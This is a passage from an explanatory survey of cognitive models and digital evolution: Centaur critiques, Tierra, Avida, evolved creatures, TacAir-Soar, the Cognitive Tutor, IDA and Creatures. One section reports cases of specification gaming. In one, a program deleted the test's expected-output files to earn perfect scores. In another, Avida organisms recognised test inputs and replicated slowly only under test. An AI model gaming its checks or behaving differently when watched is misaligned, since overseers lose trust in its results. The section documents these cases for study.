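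Liu and Ding also found that Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it does use the context. They concluded that such models need tests with unusual inputs, not that the whole approach is invalid.

Other critics objected that Centaur recalls more digits and reacts faster than people can, according to a news article in Science (2025). In ACT-R, memory decays and rules take time to fire, so the architecture has to account for these limits. A language model has such limits only if it learns them from its training data.

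Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested whether Centaur needed its training on Psych-101. They gave five current language models without that training a description of the two-step task, in which people learn which of two choices tends to lead to a reward later on. The models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. The test covered only 300 decisions, and the researchers had to estimate each model's probabilities crudely, by asking it the same question 150 times on a setting meant to give nearly identical answers. Still, if general language models can do this, success on the task is weak evidence that Centaur works like a mind.

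They call it the ascription fallacy to infer from matching behavior that the mechanism must match too. As an alternative, they score a model by

plausibility = 0.5 × structure + 0.25 × generality + 0.25 × performance.

Structure is roughly the weighted share of a psychological theory's mechanisms that the model contains. Performance covers accuracy, types of error and response times. Half the score therefore depends on having the right mechanisms, and accurate predictions cannot make up for lacking them. But someone has to choose the theory, and if it is wrong, a model can score highly by copying its mistakes.

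### Prediction and explanation

Another reply to the *Nature* article, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, praises Psych-101 as a valuable resource, but the complaint in its title is fair. When ACT-R predicts that someone will take longer to remember a fact, a researcher can identify the decay or competing facts responsible and design an experiment to change them. Centaur's predictions come from 70 billion connection strengths, without an explanation, though researchers can study these too, as the J-space experiments showed with Claude.

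Binz and colleagues mostly agree about the goal and regard Centaur as a tool for reaching it. They tested this approach on an experiment in which people choose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. They used DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to generate an explanation of people's choices. The proposed rule was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fit the data better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. It scored 181.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes complexity and on which lower is better.

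The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted correctly and the rule had not. In all of them, people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average, and the new rule scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur. They had used Centaur to learn how much of people's behavior was predictable, and they found the explanation by examining their own rule's errors. That explanation covers only one task, like most of the theories Newell had complained about.

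## Digital evolution: what the artificial life experiments found

Artificial life researchers judged a system by what evolved in it, not by how well it matched human response times. Most of all, they wanted open-ended evolution, in which new kinds of organisms never stop appearing. Their experiments produced parasites, defenses against parasites, and complex functions that nobody had programmed. But almost every system eventually stopped producing anything new, and researchers still disagree about why.

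### Tierra and its parasites

The best-known early system is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray of the University of Delaware described in 1991. In most earlier simulations of evolution, the researcher fixed the list of genes and the measure of success, and the simulator copied the winners. Ray called such simulations "dead ended, not alive" in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. He wanted programs that copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, so the only measure of success was how many copies a program left.

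Almost any random change breaks a program written in ordinary machine code, so Ray designed a simulated computer with a more forgiving language of only 32 instructions. To jump to another piece of code, a program in Tierra gives a short pattern of zeros and ones instead of an exact memory address, and the system searches outward for the nearest complementary pattern. Ray borrowed this idea from molecules, which bind where their shapes match. The simulated computer also kept the organisms from spreading to real machines as viruses.

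He wrote one ancestor by hand, 80 instructions long, which did nothing but copy itself:

1. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
3. It calls its copy procedure, which copies its instructions into the new block one at a time.
4. It divides. The offspring gets its own simulated processor, and the parent starts on another copy.

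The memory held about 60,000 instructions, and the programs took short turns on the processor. Once they had filled 80 percent of the memory, a routine called the reaper began to delete them. It usually deleted the oldest first, but programs that made errors moved up the queue. To introduce mutations, the system flipped one random bit in memory for about every 10,000 instructions it executed, and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied. It also sometimes executed an instruction slightly wrong, for example by adding two instead of one.

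Each program could write only to its own memory but could read and run any other program's code, which made parasites possible. A single mutation could turn the pattern that marked the ancestor's copy procedure into the one that marked the end of the program. The mutant then calculated its length as 45 and copied only its first 45 instructions. Its offspring had no copy procedure and couldn't reproduce alone, but when they searched for the missing pattern, they found it in a neighbor and used the neighbor's code to copy themselves. Such parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. When they became too common, hosts grew scarce, many parasites could no longer find a copy procedure, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, much like predators and prey.

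Over about a billion executed instructions, a series of defenses and counter-defenses evolved. Some hosts of 79 instructions resisted the parasites until parasites of 51 instructions got around the resistance. Hyper-parasites then evolved, including one of 80 instructions. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copy procedure, the hyper-parasite's code overwrote the parasite's record of its own location and length, so the parasite's processor copied the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions evolved in this population that could reproduce only beside others of their kind, because each relied on its neighbor's code to find its own beginning. Later, cheaters of 27 instructions, placed between these cooperators, captured the processor as it passed from one to the other.

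Ray also used Tierra for controlled experiments in ecology. With mutation switched off, he started with hosts of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million instructions only eight lengths remained. When he repeated the run with one kind of parasite added, 16 remained, including the parasite. Ecologists know of similar cases in nature, where one species keeps others from taking over.

The programs also became more efficient, which encouraged Ray's hope that people would one day breed useful software. The smallest program that could still copy itself had 22 instructions and took 146 processor steps to do so, compared with 839 for the ancestor's first copy. But each run reached a minimum length, such as 22, 27 or 30 instructions, and the programs never got shorter than that, however long he let it continue.

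### Longer programs without more complexity

In those runs every program got equal turns on the processor, which favors short programs. Ray also ran Tierra in a size-neutral mode, giving each program processor time in proportion to its length. Programs about 80 instructions long dominated for hundreds of millions of executed instructions. Then, within one or two million more, programs 400 to 800 instructions long took over. Ray described the system as showing open-ended evolution, and it would be easy to mistake a sudden increase in length for an increase in complexity.

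Russell Standish of the University of New South Wales tested whether it was one. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, treated an organism's complexity as the amount of its code that affects its behavior. A simple version of his measure is

C = ℓ − Σ log<sub>32</sub> n<sub>i</sub>,

where ℓ is the program's length and n<sub>i</sub> is the number of the 32 possible instructions at position i that leave its behavior unchanged. If only the existing instruction works, n<sub>i</sub> is 1 and the position adds one full instruction to the total. If any instruction would do, n<sub>i</sub> is 32 and the position adds nothing. To decide whether two programs behaved the same, he matched each of them against other organisms from the run and compared the results.

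In a size-neutral run of six billion instructions, programs grew to 526 instructions long, but their complexity did not increase. Standish identified 26 distinct types of program and scored their complexity with a fuller estimate that allowed for combinations of mutations. The ancestor was the most complex, with a score of 70, while one program of 397 instructions scored 34. The additional length was mostly code that did nothing.

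Penalizing length makes programs shrink, and having no penalty lets them fill up with junk, so a mild penalty might work better than either. Standish tried a range of settings in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*. In the best run, a program nearly twice as complex as the ancestor appeared within the first 50 million instructions, but after about four billion only simple new types appeared. He also suspected that ordinary random-number software was holding evolution back, since an algorithm can't create new information, so he replaced it with a generator that draws on physical randomness in the computer. In a pilot study, any difference this made was too small to be convincing.

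According to Standish, most people equate open-ended evolution with growing complexity. In that sense, his measurements refute Ray's claim for runs of this length.

### Avida and the evolution of EQU

In 1993 Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida, a successor to Tierra, at the California Institute of Technology. O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, quotes Adami as saying that without Ray's work, "mine wouldn't have existed". The main addition, which *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* describes, was that programs could earn extra processor time by performing computations. This let experimenters set problems for evolution and vary the rewards.

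In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (*Nature*, 2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study the old problem of how a complex organ such as an eye could evolve gradually, when it seems useless until all its parts are in place. Darwin's answer was that the earlier stages were useful too, sometimes for other purposes.

The researchers chose a logic function called EQU as their complex feature. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 at each position where they match. Avida's instruction set has only one logic operation, NAND, and a program has to combine at least five NAND operations to perform EQU. The researchers rewarded nine functions, including EQU. Performing one of the simplest doubled the processor time a program received, and harder functions multiplied it by more, up to 32 times for EQU.

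Each population began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor of 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. A copy contained about 0.2 mutations on average at first, and the runs lasted for the equivalent of nearly 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
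|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46 percent) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34 percent) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, although they produced an average of 21.5 million different genotypes, compared with 12.2 million in the populations rewarded for all nine functions. Without rewards for the simpler functions, selection did not preserve the pieces from which EQU could have evolved.

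None of the eight simpler functions was essential, however. Just before EQU appeared, the parent organisms could perform between four and eight of them, and each was missing in at least one of the 23 successful populations. The gap between 46 and 34 percent is also small enough to be due to chance.

In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. A single mutation had completed EQU, and 22 of the 35 instructions were also needed for simpler functions. This is evidence against the argument by supporters of intelligent design that such a feature can't evolve step by step.

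Some steps were harmful. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU disabled one of the simplest functions and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed it in the first organism that could perform EQU, the organism lost that ability. The same test gave the same result in two other populations. A search method that rejects every harmful change would not have found these routes.

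The experiment is very good evidence that a complex function can evolve from simpler ones if these are useful in themselves. It doesn't show where the useful simpler functions come from. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" and replied that evolutionary theory requires such intermediate steps. Their reply answers critics of Darwin, but it helps less with open-ended evolution, because the experimenters chose all nine rewards. Once a population could perform all nine functions, it had no more logic problems to solve.

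Some biologists doubted that Avida had much to do with nature. Francisco Ayala told O'Neill, "Computers can give you only what you put in." Paul Rainey, who studied evolution in bacteria, thought Avida left out the constantly changing interactions between organisms. Avida's developers were already working on that. Ofria later reran the EQU experiment with a limited supply of the numbers that programs used in their computations, which allowed several species to coexist. According to Discover magazine (2005), every population then evolved EQU, in a fifth of the time. Ofria suspected that more species meant more opportunities for success.

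In a later Avida study, *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, a parasite infected a host by performing the same logic function that the host used to take in resources. A host could then benefit from switching to another function, even if it was otherwise no better. Competition between organisms can therefore partly replace a reward scheme, although the researchers still supplied the list of functions.

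Digital evolution has held up as a method. *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* calls Avida the most widely used software in the field and lists studies on subjects from the evolution of sex to cooperation.

### Sims's creatures and their successors

Karl Sims, who worked at the computer company Thinking Machines, evolved bodies along with the networks that controlled them. In 1994 he presented simulated creatures, built from blocks, that could swim, walk, jump or follow a light. Each creature's genome was a graph in which each node described a block, its joint and its control circuits. A node could connect back to itself, so one description of a segment could produce a whole tail, and several connections to the same node could produce several identical legs. Sims usually kept the best fifth of a population of 300, replaced the rest with altered offspring of the survivors,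 and repeated this for 50 to 100 generations. Some of the swimmers paddled with flippers, and others moved through the water like snakes.

Sims needed one of the large Connection Machines, but by 2001 several groups had reproduced his results on ordinary PCs, as Taylor and Massey describe in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. Evolved creatures mostly did not become much more elaborate after that, although faster computers should have made this possible. In *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines*, Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2017) counted an average of six segments in the creatures in Sims's pictures, and noted that surveys of later evolved robots showed no significant increase in size or complexity. In 2024, *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* described evolved soft robots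 as still struggling to surpass his creatures in complexity.

Researchers first suspected the search algorithms, the way genomes described bodies, or tasks too easy to reward complexity. They designed methods to fix each of these problems, but none clearly improved on Sims's work. A newer explanation starts from the observation that bodies stop changing early in a run. *The Dynamic of Body and Brain Co-Evolution* (2020) reports that this happens after a few hundred generations, and that improvements then become rare.

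Cheney and colleagues blame the way body and controller adapt to each other. Suppose a four-legged robot has evolved to swing its legs with just enough force to take a step. A mutation that makes the legs longer could eventually make it faster, but at first the old controller pushes too weakly and the robot stumbles. Selection removes the mutation before the controller can adjust.

To test this, they gave robots with new bodies temporary protection. A robot could be replaced only by a better one whose controller had had no more time to adapt to its body. Over 30 runs of 5,000 generations each, soft robots traveled an average of 21.7 voxels (the small cubes that make up their bodies) when evolved in the usual way and 32.0 when evolved with protection. This alone does not prove the explanation, because protection also keeps the population more varied. Traveling farther also does not make a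 robot more complex, so this was only a first step toward getting beyond Sims.

### Measuring open-ended evolution

Recognizing that a robot travels farther is easier than telling whether a whole system keeps producing something new. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard suggested measuring how long the system's components persist. Each component, such as a genotype in a computer model or a group of animals in the fossil record, adds to its activity score for as long as it exists, so useful components tend to build up high scores. Because a useless component can also survive by luck, they run a neutral "shadow" of the model in which selection is random, and discount the activity that arises there.

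Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, combined three statistics. Diversity, D, is the number of components present. New activity measures how many new components have lasted long enough to count as adaptive. Mean cumulative activity is the average score,

Ā<sub>cum</sub> = (1/D) Σ a<sub>i</sub>,

where a<sub>i</sub> is the score of component i. If no new adaptive components appear, the system is in class 1. If they do appear but total activity (D × Ā<sub>cum</sub>) levels off, it is in class 2. In class 3, new adaptive components keep appearing and total activity grows without limit. This can happen because diversity keeps rising, because the components' average score does, or both.

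By Bedau's evolutionary statistics, the fossil record since the Cambrian is in class 3, the highest class, but John Holland's Echo, a computer model of interacting agents, is not. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Tierra also fell short and that no artificial system had yet reached class 3.

Others soon met the challenge, but their results cast doubt on the test. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built a series of toy models until one showed unbounded activity. He found this success underwhelming and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than the statistics captured. Alastair Channon's Geb, a world of evolving agents controlled by neural networks, was a more serious candidate. Channon showed in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* that it passed, but he also listed making the test more rigorous among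 the field's most important open problems. Even a more rigorous statistic could show only that activity had grown during a finite run, not that it would never level off.

*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) still defends the 1998 classification as the best available test, though it notes that few people use it. The classification can't show whether new activity builds on earlier innovations or merely recombines them. MODES, a newer set of measures, covers more features of evolving systems, but according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), some of its measures make sense only in Avida. The same paper reports that researchers don't fully agree on what open-ended evolution is.

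In 2000, researchers at the seventh Artificial Life conference drew up a list of open problems, modeled on the one David Hilbert set for mathematics a century earlier. According to Standish, the list had 14 problems in three groups, which covered how life arises from nonliving matter, what living systems can and can't do, and how life relates to mind, machines and culture. About six were related to open-ended evolution, which Standish called by far the biggest issue at the meeting.

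Of those six, the questions about measurement have seen the most progress. Researchers now have several tests instead of one, and some researchers treat open-endedness as a matter of degree. They have also extended the subject to cultural evolution, which belongs to the list's third group. The central questions have seen much less progress. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) lists two open tasks: finding a theory that leads to usable measures and algorithms, and re-creating something like biological evolution artificially. Problem 6 on the list was to determine what is inevitable in the open-ended evolution of life. That would require comparing several open-ended systems, and life on Earth is still the only undisputed one.

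### Why the novelty runs out

*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) states that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. The cause could be too little computation, too simple a world, or a wrong idea of what to look for.

The first explanation has some support. Standish acknowledged that his Tierra run was not especially long, and individual organisms on Earth changed little in complexity for roughly the first two billion years. He also pointed out that people could only have evolved on a planet where complexity grew, so Earth's history is a poor guide to how often that happens. If such growth is extremely rare, researchers may need to try a vast number of worlds instead of running one for longer. But Ray's shrinking programs stopped at their limits no matter how long he waited, and Sims's successors achieved little additional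 complexity despite having much more computing power.

Tim Taylor of the University of Edinburgh blamed the limited innovation on the design of the artificial worlds. In *Creativity in Evolution*, he argued that parasites appeared in Tierra because Ray's design made them very easy to find, which is consistent with a one-bit change to the ancestor being enough to produce one. Later innovations were mostly "more-of-the-same", such as more efficient code. On Earth, by contrast, organisms began to use light and sound, took to the air, and joined into multicellular bodies. A program in Tierra can sense little apart from other programs' code and has few ways of affecting those programs.

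The Avida results support Taylor, since organisms there became more complex when researchers gave them more to do. But a richer environment may not be enough. Ray moved Tierra onto a network of computers, hoping that the Internet's natural variety would lead to a rapid increase in new forms. His team kept multicellular programs from reverting to single cells, but according to Standish the programs did not grow more complex. Taylor could reply that organisms also need to be able to evolve new ways of sensing and using their environment.

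Researchers may instead have been measuring the wrong thing. In his later paper, Standish observed little clear evidence that individual organisms have become more complex since the Cambrian, whereas the diversity of life seems to have grown exponentially. He suggested measuring whole ecosystems, though nobody had a good theory of how to do so. This is a sensible criticism of his own earlier test, but Tierra also fell short on Bedau's statistics, which do take diversity into account.

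The explanation that best fits the evidence is that the artificial worlds were too simple. Nobody has confirmed this by building a world whose evolution most researchers accept as open-ended, so we still don't know whether the field can achieve its largest ambition.

### Early cases of specification gaming

Digital evolution often produced solutions that scored well on the stated objective in ways the researchers had not intended, which is now called specification gaming or reward hacking. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, first posted in 2018 and published in 2020, collected 32 cases of surprising evolution, many of this kind.

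When Sims first tried to evolve walking, he scored creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, some of them turning somersaults to get farther. He fixed this by letting every creature settle before scoring began. Years later, Peter Krcah tried to evolve jumping and scored the height of each creature's center of gravity, which sometimes produced towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. This time some creatures evolved into long poles that toppled headfirst and swung their feet into the air.

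Another case involved GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. Researchers scored each candidate program by how closely its output matched the correct output, which they had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores although they were still plainly broken. One of them had deleted the files, and the test gave full marks when there was nothing to compare.

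In the third case, from Avida, Ofria wanted to stop organisms from evolving faster replication, so he measured every new mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then rose again. He found that he had used the same inputs in every test, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. When he made the inputs match the normal environment, organisms evolved that performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test and then replicated faster. He succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment.

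These accounts are best read as case reports. They show that something can happen and, since the researchers could inspect the code, usually how it happened, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose a set of "greatest hits", which excluded uneventful experiments. They think the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected, though this is an informed impression, not a measurement. Still, similar failures in unrelated projects with different software and goals are good evidence that the problem does not come from one badly designed system.

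Researchers noticed the problem early. In 1994 Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug in the simulated physics, and the video on his page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes outtakes of creatures that found unexpected ways to cheat. Two more of the collected cases date from 1997. In one, a program won games of five-in-a-row by requesting a move so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. Researchers left most such cases unpublished, sharing them in conversation or as jokes in conference talks. They usually treated the behavior as a bug to fix before the real experiment could continue.

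## Use: systems that left the laboratory

Nobody outside the field depended on Tierra or Avida. A few other systems from the 1990s programs had to satisfy people with practical concerns, including flight instructors, algebra teachers, Navy personnel officers and people who wanted a virtual pet.

Users like these are good judges of whether a system works, but they rarely have reason to find out why. A working system supports the theory behind it only if it would probably have worked less well had the theory been false. This condition is hard to meet because every useful system also contains plenty of ordinary engineering and hand-written knowledge.

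### Simulated pilots

TacAir-Soar is a Soar program that flies simulated military aircraft. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California began it in 1992 with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Large simulated battles need far more aircraft than there are pilots to fly them, and earlier programs relied on a human operator for decisions that required judgment. A TacAir-Soar aircraft receives orders, flies the mission, reacts to threats and communicates with other aircraft over a simulated radio without an operator.

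By the late 1990s, TacAir-Soar had about 5,200 production rules. Its largest test was Synthetic Theater of War 1997, a continuous 48-hour training exercise with 722 scheduled flights. According to *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999), the program flew all the U.S. fixed-wing aircraft.

The Air Force then tried TacAir-Soar with human pilots. *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises* (Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison) describes a week of training in July 1998 in which TacAir-Soar's aircraft joined F-16 pilots in simulators for attacks on airfields and air defenses. It reports over 200 sorties, while Jones and colleagues report 174 missions.

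During the first two days, TacAir-Soar shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainees did, although the instructors wanted the trainees, as escorts, to hold off the enemy while TacAir-Soar's aircraft did the bombing. By the third day the two were shooting down about the same number, and by the end of the week the trainees were protecting the bombers so well that almost all of them reached their targets. The trainees clearly improved, but they might have improved as much with simpler simulated aircraft.

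At one point a pilot who had lost his flight leader joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and followed it for some distance. Nielsen and colleagues cite this as evidence that the program was hard to tell from a human, but it is one incident involving a confused pilot, and they had also noticed that the program corrected its course jerkily. In a demonstration later that year, pilots led a TacAir-Soar wingman by voice after spending about five minutes learning its vocabulary. One pilot worded his orders so loosely that the wingman drifted out of sight. When he told it to turn, it asked him to authenticate himself, as procedure required for an unknown order.

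Nielsen worked for Soar Technology, a company founded to bring these programs into military use, so he had a reason to report favorably on them. Even so, the exercises are convincing evidence that Soar's way of choosing actions works as a method for building agents, even with thousands of rules and at the speed of a simulated battle.

TacAir-Soar's use in training does not show that pilots think the way Soar does. *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition* (Jones and Laird, 1997) presented the system to cognitive scientists as a model of the mind as well as a training tool. But its developers took its rules from military doctrine and interviews with experts, and linked individual rules to those documents. A program and a pilot that follow the same doctrine will behave much alike, even if they reason differently. To test Soar itself, the developers would have had to compare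 its delays and mistakes with those of pilots, or put the same knowledge into a different architecture and see which one behaved more like a person.

### An algebra tutor built on ACT-R

John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon started building tutoring programs in the 1980s, partly to test his theory of how people learn skills. Their algebra tutor reached Pittsburgh classrooms in the early 1990s. In 1998 members of the group founded Carnegie Learning to sell it as Cognitive Tutor. Hundreds of thousands of students have used the software, and the company still sells a descendant called MATHia.

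The tutor contains production rules for solving problems, including rules that produce common mistakes. Each time a student takes a step, the software searches for a rule that produces it. A student who turns 3x + 6 = 12 into 3x = 18 has probably added 6 to the right side instead of subtracting it, so the tutor can give a hint about that error.

The tutor also estimates which rules the student already knows, so that it can choose suitable problems. If p is the estimated probability that the student knows a rule, then after a correct step it becomes

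p<sub>correct</sub> = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g],

where s is the chance of slipping on a rule the student knows and g is the chance of guessing right without knowing it. The student may also learn the rule from the step itself, with probability t, so the final estimate is

p<sub>new</sub> = p<sub>correct</sub> + (1 − p<sub>correct</sub>)t.

Suppose p starts at 0.4, s is 0.1, and g and t are both 0.2. One correct step raises p to 0.80, and a second raises it to 0.96, just above the usual mastery threshold of 0.95. If the student gets the first step wrong, p falls to 0.26.

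The production rules come from Anderson's theory, but this calculation uses very little else from ACT-R. It has no activation, no buffers and no 50-millisecond cycle. It assumes that a student either knows a rule or doesn't, and never forgets one, although forgetting is what ACT-R explains best about human memory.

### The RAND trial

In 2007 the U.S. Department of Education gave the research organization RAND a grant to find out whether the Cognitive Tutor algebra course worked in ordinary schools. RAND recruited about 150 middle and high schools in seven states, matched them in pairs, and randomly assigned one school in each pair to adopt the course for two years while the other kept its existing one. Each year's students took an algebra test at the end of the year.

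In the first year, students in the Cognitive Tutor schools did no better than students in the other schools. In the second year, with new students, the estimated gain was about eight percentile points, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, in both high schools and middle schools, but it was statistically significant only in the high schools. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the group to the 58th percentile. The news site K-12 Dive got both the measure and the year wrong when it reported an 8 percent jump in scores after one year.

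This is strong evidence by the standards of educational research. The government's reviewers at the What Works Clearinghouse gave the high school trial their top rating for design in *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016). In 2009 they had reviewed 14 earlier studies of the course and accepted only one as sound.

But the Cognitive Tutor schools had adopted a whole course, not just the software. Students split their time between ordinary lessons and the software, and teachers received training materials, an implementation guide and a book of resources. K-12 Dive notes that teachers in these schools reported more group work, and that RAND could not tell whether the software or the whole program had caused the gain.

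Students gained in only one of the two years, and ACT-R can't explain the difference because the theory behind the tutor was the same in both. Teachers may have needed a year to get used to the course, or the difference may be partly chance.

*Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) also analyzed the trial's computer logs and found that students frequently moved on from a section without showing they had mastered it. The tutor's estimates of what each student knew therefore controlled their progress less than the designers intended. Students may have benefited simply from working through many well-chosen problems with immediate feedback, which should help under nearly any theory of learning.

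The tutors did produce some evidence about the theory, though it came from the details of students' errors and not from their final scores. Using an earlier tutor for the programming language LISP, Anderson's group plotted students' error rates on each production rule against how often they had needed that rule, and the errors fell along a smooth curve. When the group plotted errors by the order of the problems instead, the curve was ragged, because each new problem mixed practiced rules with new ones. If students had been learning whole problem types, plotting by rule should not have produced the smoother curve. This supports the claim that people learn skills in pieces about the size of a production rule. The evidence would be stronger if researchers always fixed their list of rules before seeing the data, since they can otherwise split or merge rules until the curves look smooth.

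### A workspace for assigning sailors

Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, went further than Anderson's group and designed office software around a theory of consciousness. U.S. Navy sailors need a new job at the end of each tour of duty, and about 300 personnel officers, called detailers, arrange these moves. They have to fill the Navy's vacancies and follow about sixty policies while keeping moving costs down and, where possible, giving sailors what they want.

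Franklin designed IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent) to take over a detailer's work, including negotiating with sailors by email. Franklin (2003) writes in *IDA, a Software Agent Cognitive System* that he also wanted it to model human thought. He based it on Baars's global workspace theory.

Most of IDA consists of codelets, small programs that each do one simple job and otherwise wait for a situation they can recognize. They correspond to the specialized processes in Baars's theory. Franklin, Baars and colleagues (2005), in *The Role of Consciousness in Memory*, divide IDA's cycle into nine steps. If a sailor writes to ask for a job near San Diego, it goes as follows:

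1. Perception codelets search the email for features such as a name, a pay grade or a place. They activate nodes in a network of concepts, which settles on an interpretation.
2. IDA puts the interpretation and some of the data into working memory.
3. It uses these as cues to retrieve related material from long-term memory and from a memory of recent events that fades within hours.
4. Attention codelets, each watching for a particular kind of situation, gather the codelets that carry relevant information. The resulting coalitions compete.
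5. One coalition wins the workspace, and IDA broadcasts its contents to every codelet.
6. Codelets that can use the information respond.
7. They set up suitable sequences of actions, fill in details such as the sailor's name, and add activation to the actions that now seem relevant.
8. IDA chooses the most active of the actions whose preconditions hold, provided its activation is above a threshold.
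9. IDA carries out the action, such as searching the list of vacancies, and starts a new codelet to watch for the result, especially a failure.

Franklin and colleagues propose that people go through a similar cycle five to ten times a second. Each cycle does very little, so answering an email takes many. In 2003 the short-lived memory in step 3 had been designed but not yet implemented.

To compare jobs, IDA gives each one a score,

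fitness = Σ w<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(sailor, job),

where each f<sub>i</sub> rates the match on one issue, such as moving costs or the rule that sea duty follows shore duty, and w<sub>i</sub> is the importance of that issue. IDA then works out a schedule for the best candidates, with leave, travel and perhaps training, to see whether the sailor could arrive when the job needs filling.

Several codelets make the final choice together. One attention codelet proposes a job by getting its proposal into the workspace. Others, with different priorities, can object or propose another job. If none does so within a set time, a timekeeper codelet marks the job as one to offer. Franklin took this procedure from the psychologist William James, who thought that people act on an idea unless an opposing idea comes to mind. Two codelets could go on proposing rival jobs forever, so each repeated proposal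 gets less activation and the timekeeper waits less and less.

Franklin reported that detailers who watched IDA typically nodded and remarked, "Yes, that's how I do it." According to the 2005 article, IDA had matched the performance of human detailers. But in the period Franklin describes in *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work*, no sailor looking for a job used it. He explains that IDA had corresponded only with detailers playing the part of sailors, and that it covered one community, aircraft technicians. It could do everything in a detailer's job except write the final orders.

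Two years into the five-year project, the Navy had changed its request to a system of many software agents, one for every command and one for each of its more than 300,000 sailors. Franklin's group finished IDA as a basis for that system and produced a first demonstration. As late as June 2005, *Technology Review of Multi-Agent Systems and Tools* (Fang, Reed and colleagues, 2005) compared toolkits from other suppliers for a web-based version, and some 300 detailers were still making the assignments. Detailers also made the final matches in 2022, according to CNA's *Navy Enlisted Detailing Marketplace Assignment Algorithm* (2022). CDO Magazine reported that a Navy official later said staff had been placing sailors manually "up to this point", before a new AI pilot project that recommends ten jobs to each sailor.

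IDA never got beyond a successful trial with experts. The Navy changed the plan before IDA was complete because of the kind of system it wanted, so this outcome is not evidence against the global workspace.

The trial provides little evidence for the theory either. Detailers may have recognized their own reasoning in IDA's results because it applied the same policies and weighed the same costs. The scoring formula comes from standard operations research and would rank the jobs identically in a program with no workspace. The obvious test would have been to compare IDA with a version that kept the formula but replaced the competition and broadcast with a fixed sequence of steps. In Baars's theory, the workspace is most useful in new or difficult situations, but sailors' emails fell into a few dozen predictable types, so a simpler program might have done just as well.

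Franklin and colleagues acknowledged that their model did not predict numerical data from experiments, and they asked why anyone should believe hypotheses derived from it. One of their answers was that IDA implements much of the workspace theory and that brain research increasingly supports the theory. That may be a reason to take IDA seriously as a model of people, but it rests on IDA's design and the evidence for the theory, so IDA's success with the detailers does not strengthen it.

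IDA did show that Baars's verbal theory could be made precise enough to run as a program. Franklin had to decide how coalitions form, what happens after a broadcast and when a decision is final, and some of those choices became hypotheses that psychologists could test. His group later moved toward such tests. In *LIDA*, Franklin, Madl and colleagues (2014) describe a successor to IDA that can learn, and four programs built with it that reproduce the results of experiments on people. They take no position on whether any such program has subjective experience.

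### Creatures and its customers

Creatures, a commercial computer game released in Britain in 1996, used ideas from connectionism and artificial life. Its designer, Steve Grand, gave players an island world in which to hatch, teach and breed small furry animals called norns. Each norn had a neural network with roughly 1,000 neurons and 5,000 connections. The neurons were divided into groups that Grand called lobes. One lobe determined which object the norn attended to and another which action it took.

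A simulated biochemistry drove the learning. Hunger, pain and loneliness were chemicals in the norn's body. When a hungry norn ate, its hunger chemical fell and the reaction released a reward chemical, which strengthened the connections that had just been active. Players could also reward a norn by tickling it or punish it by slapping it.

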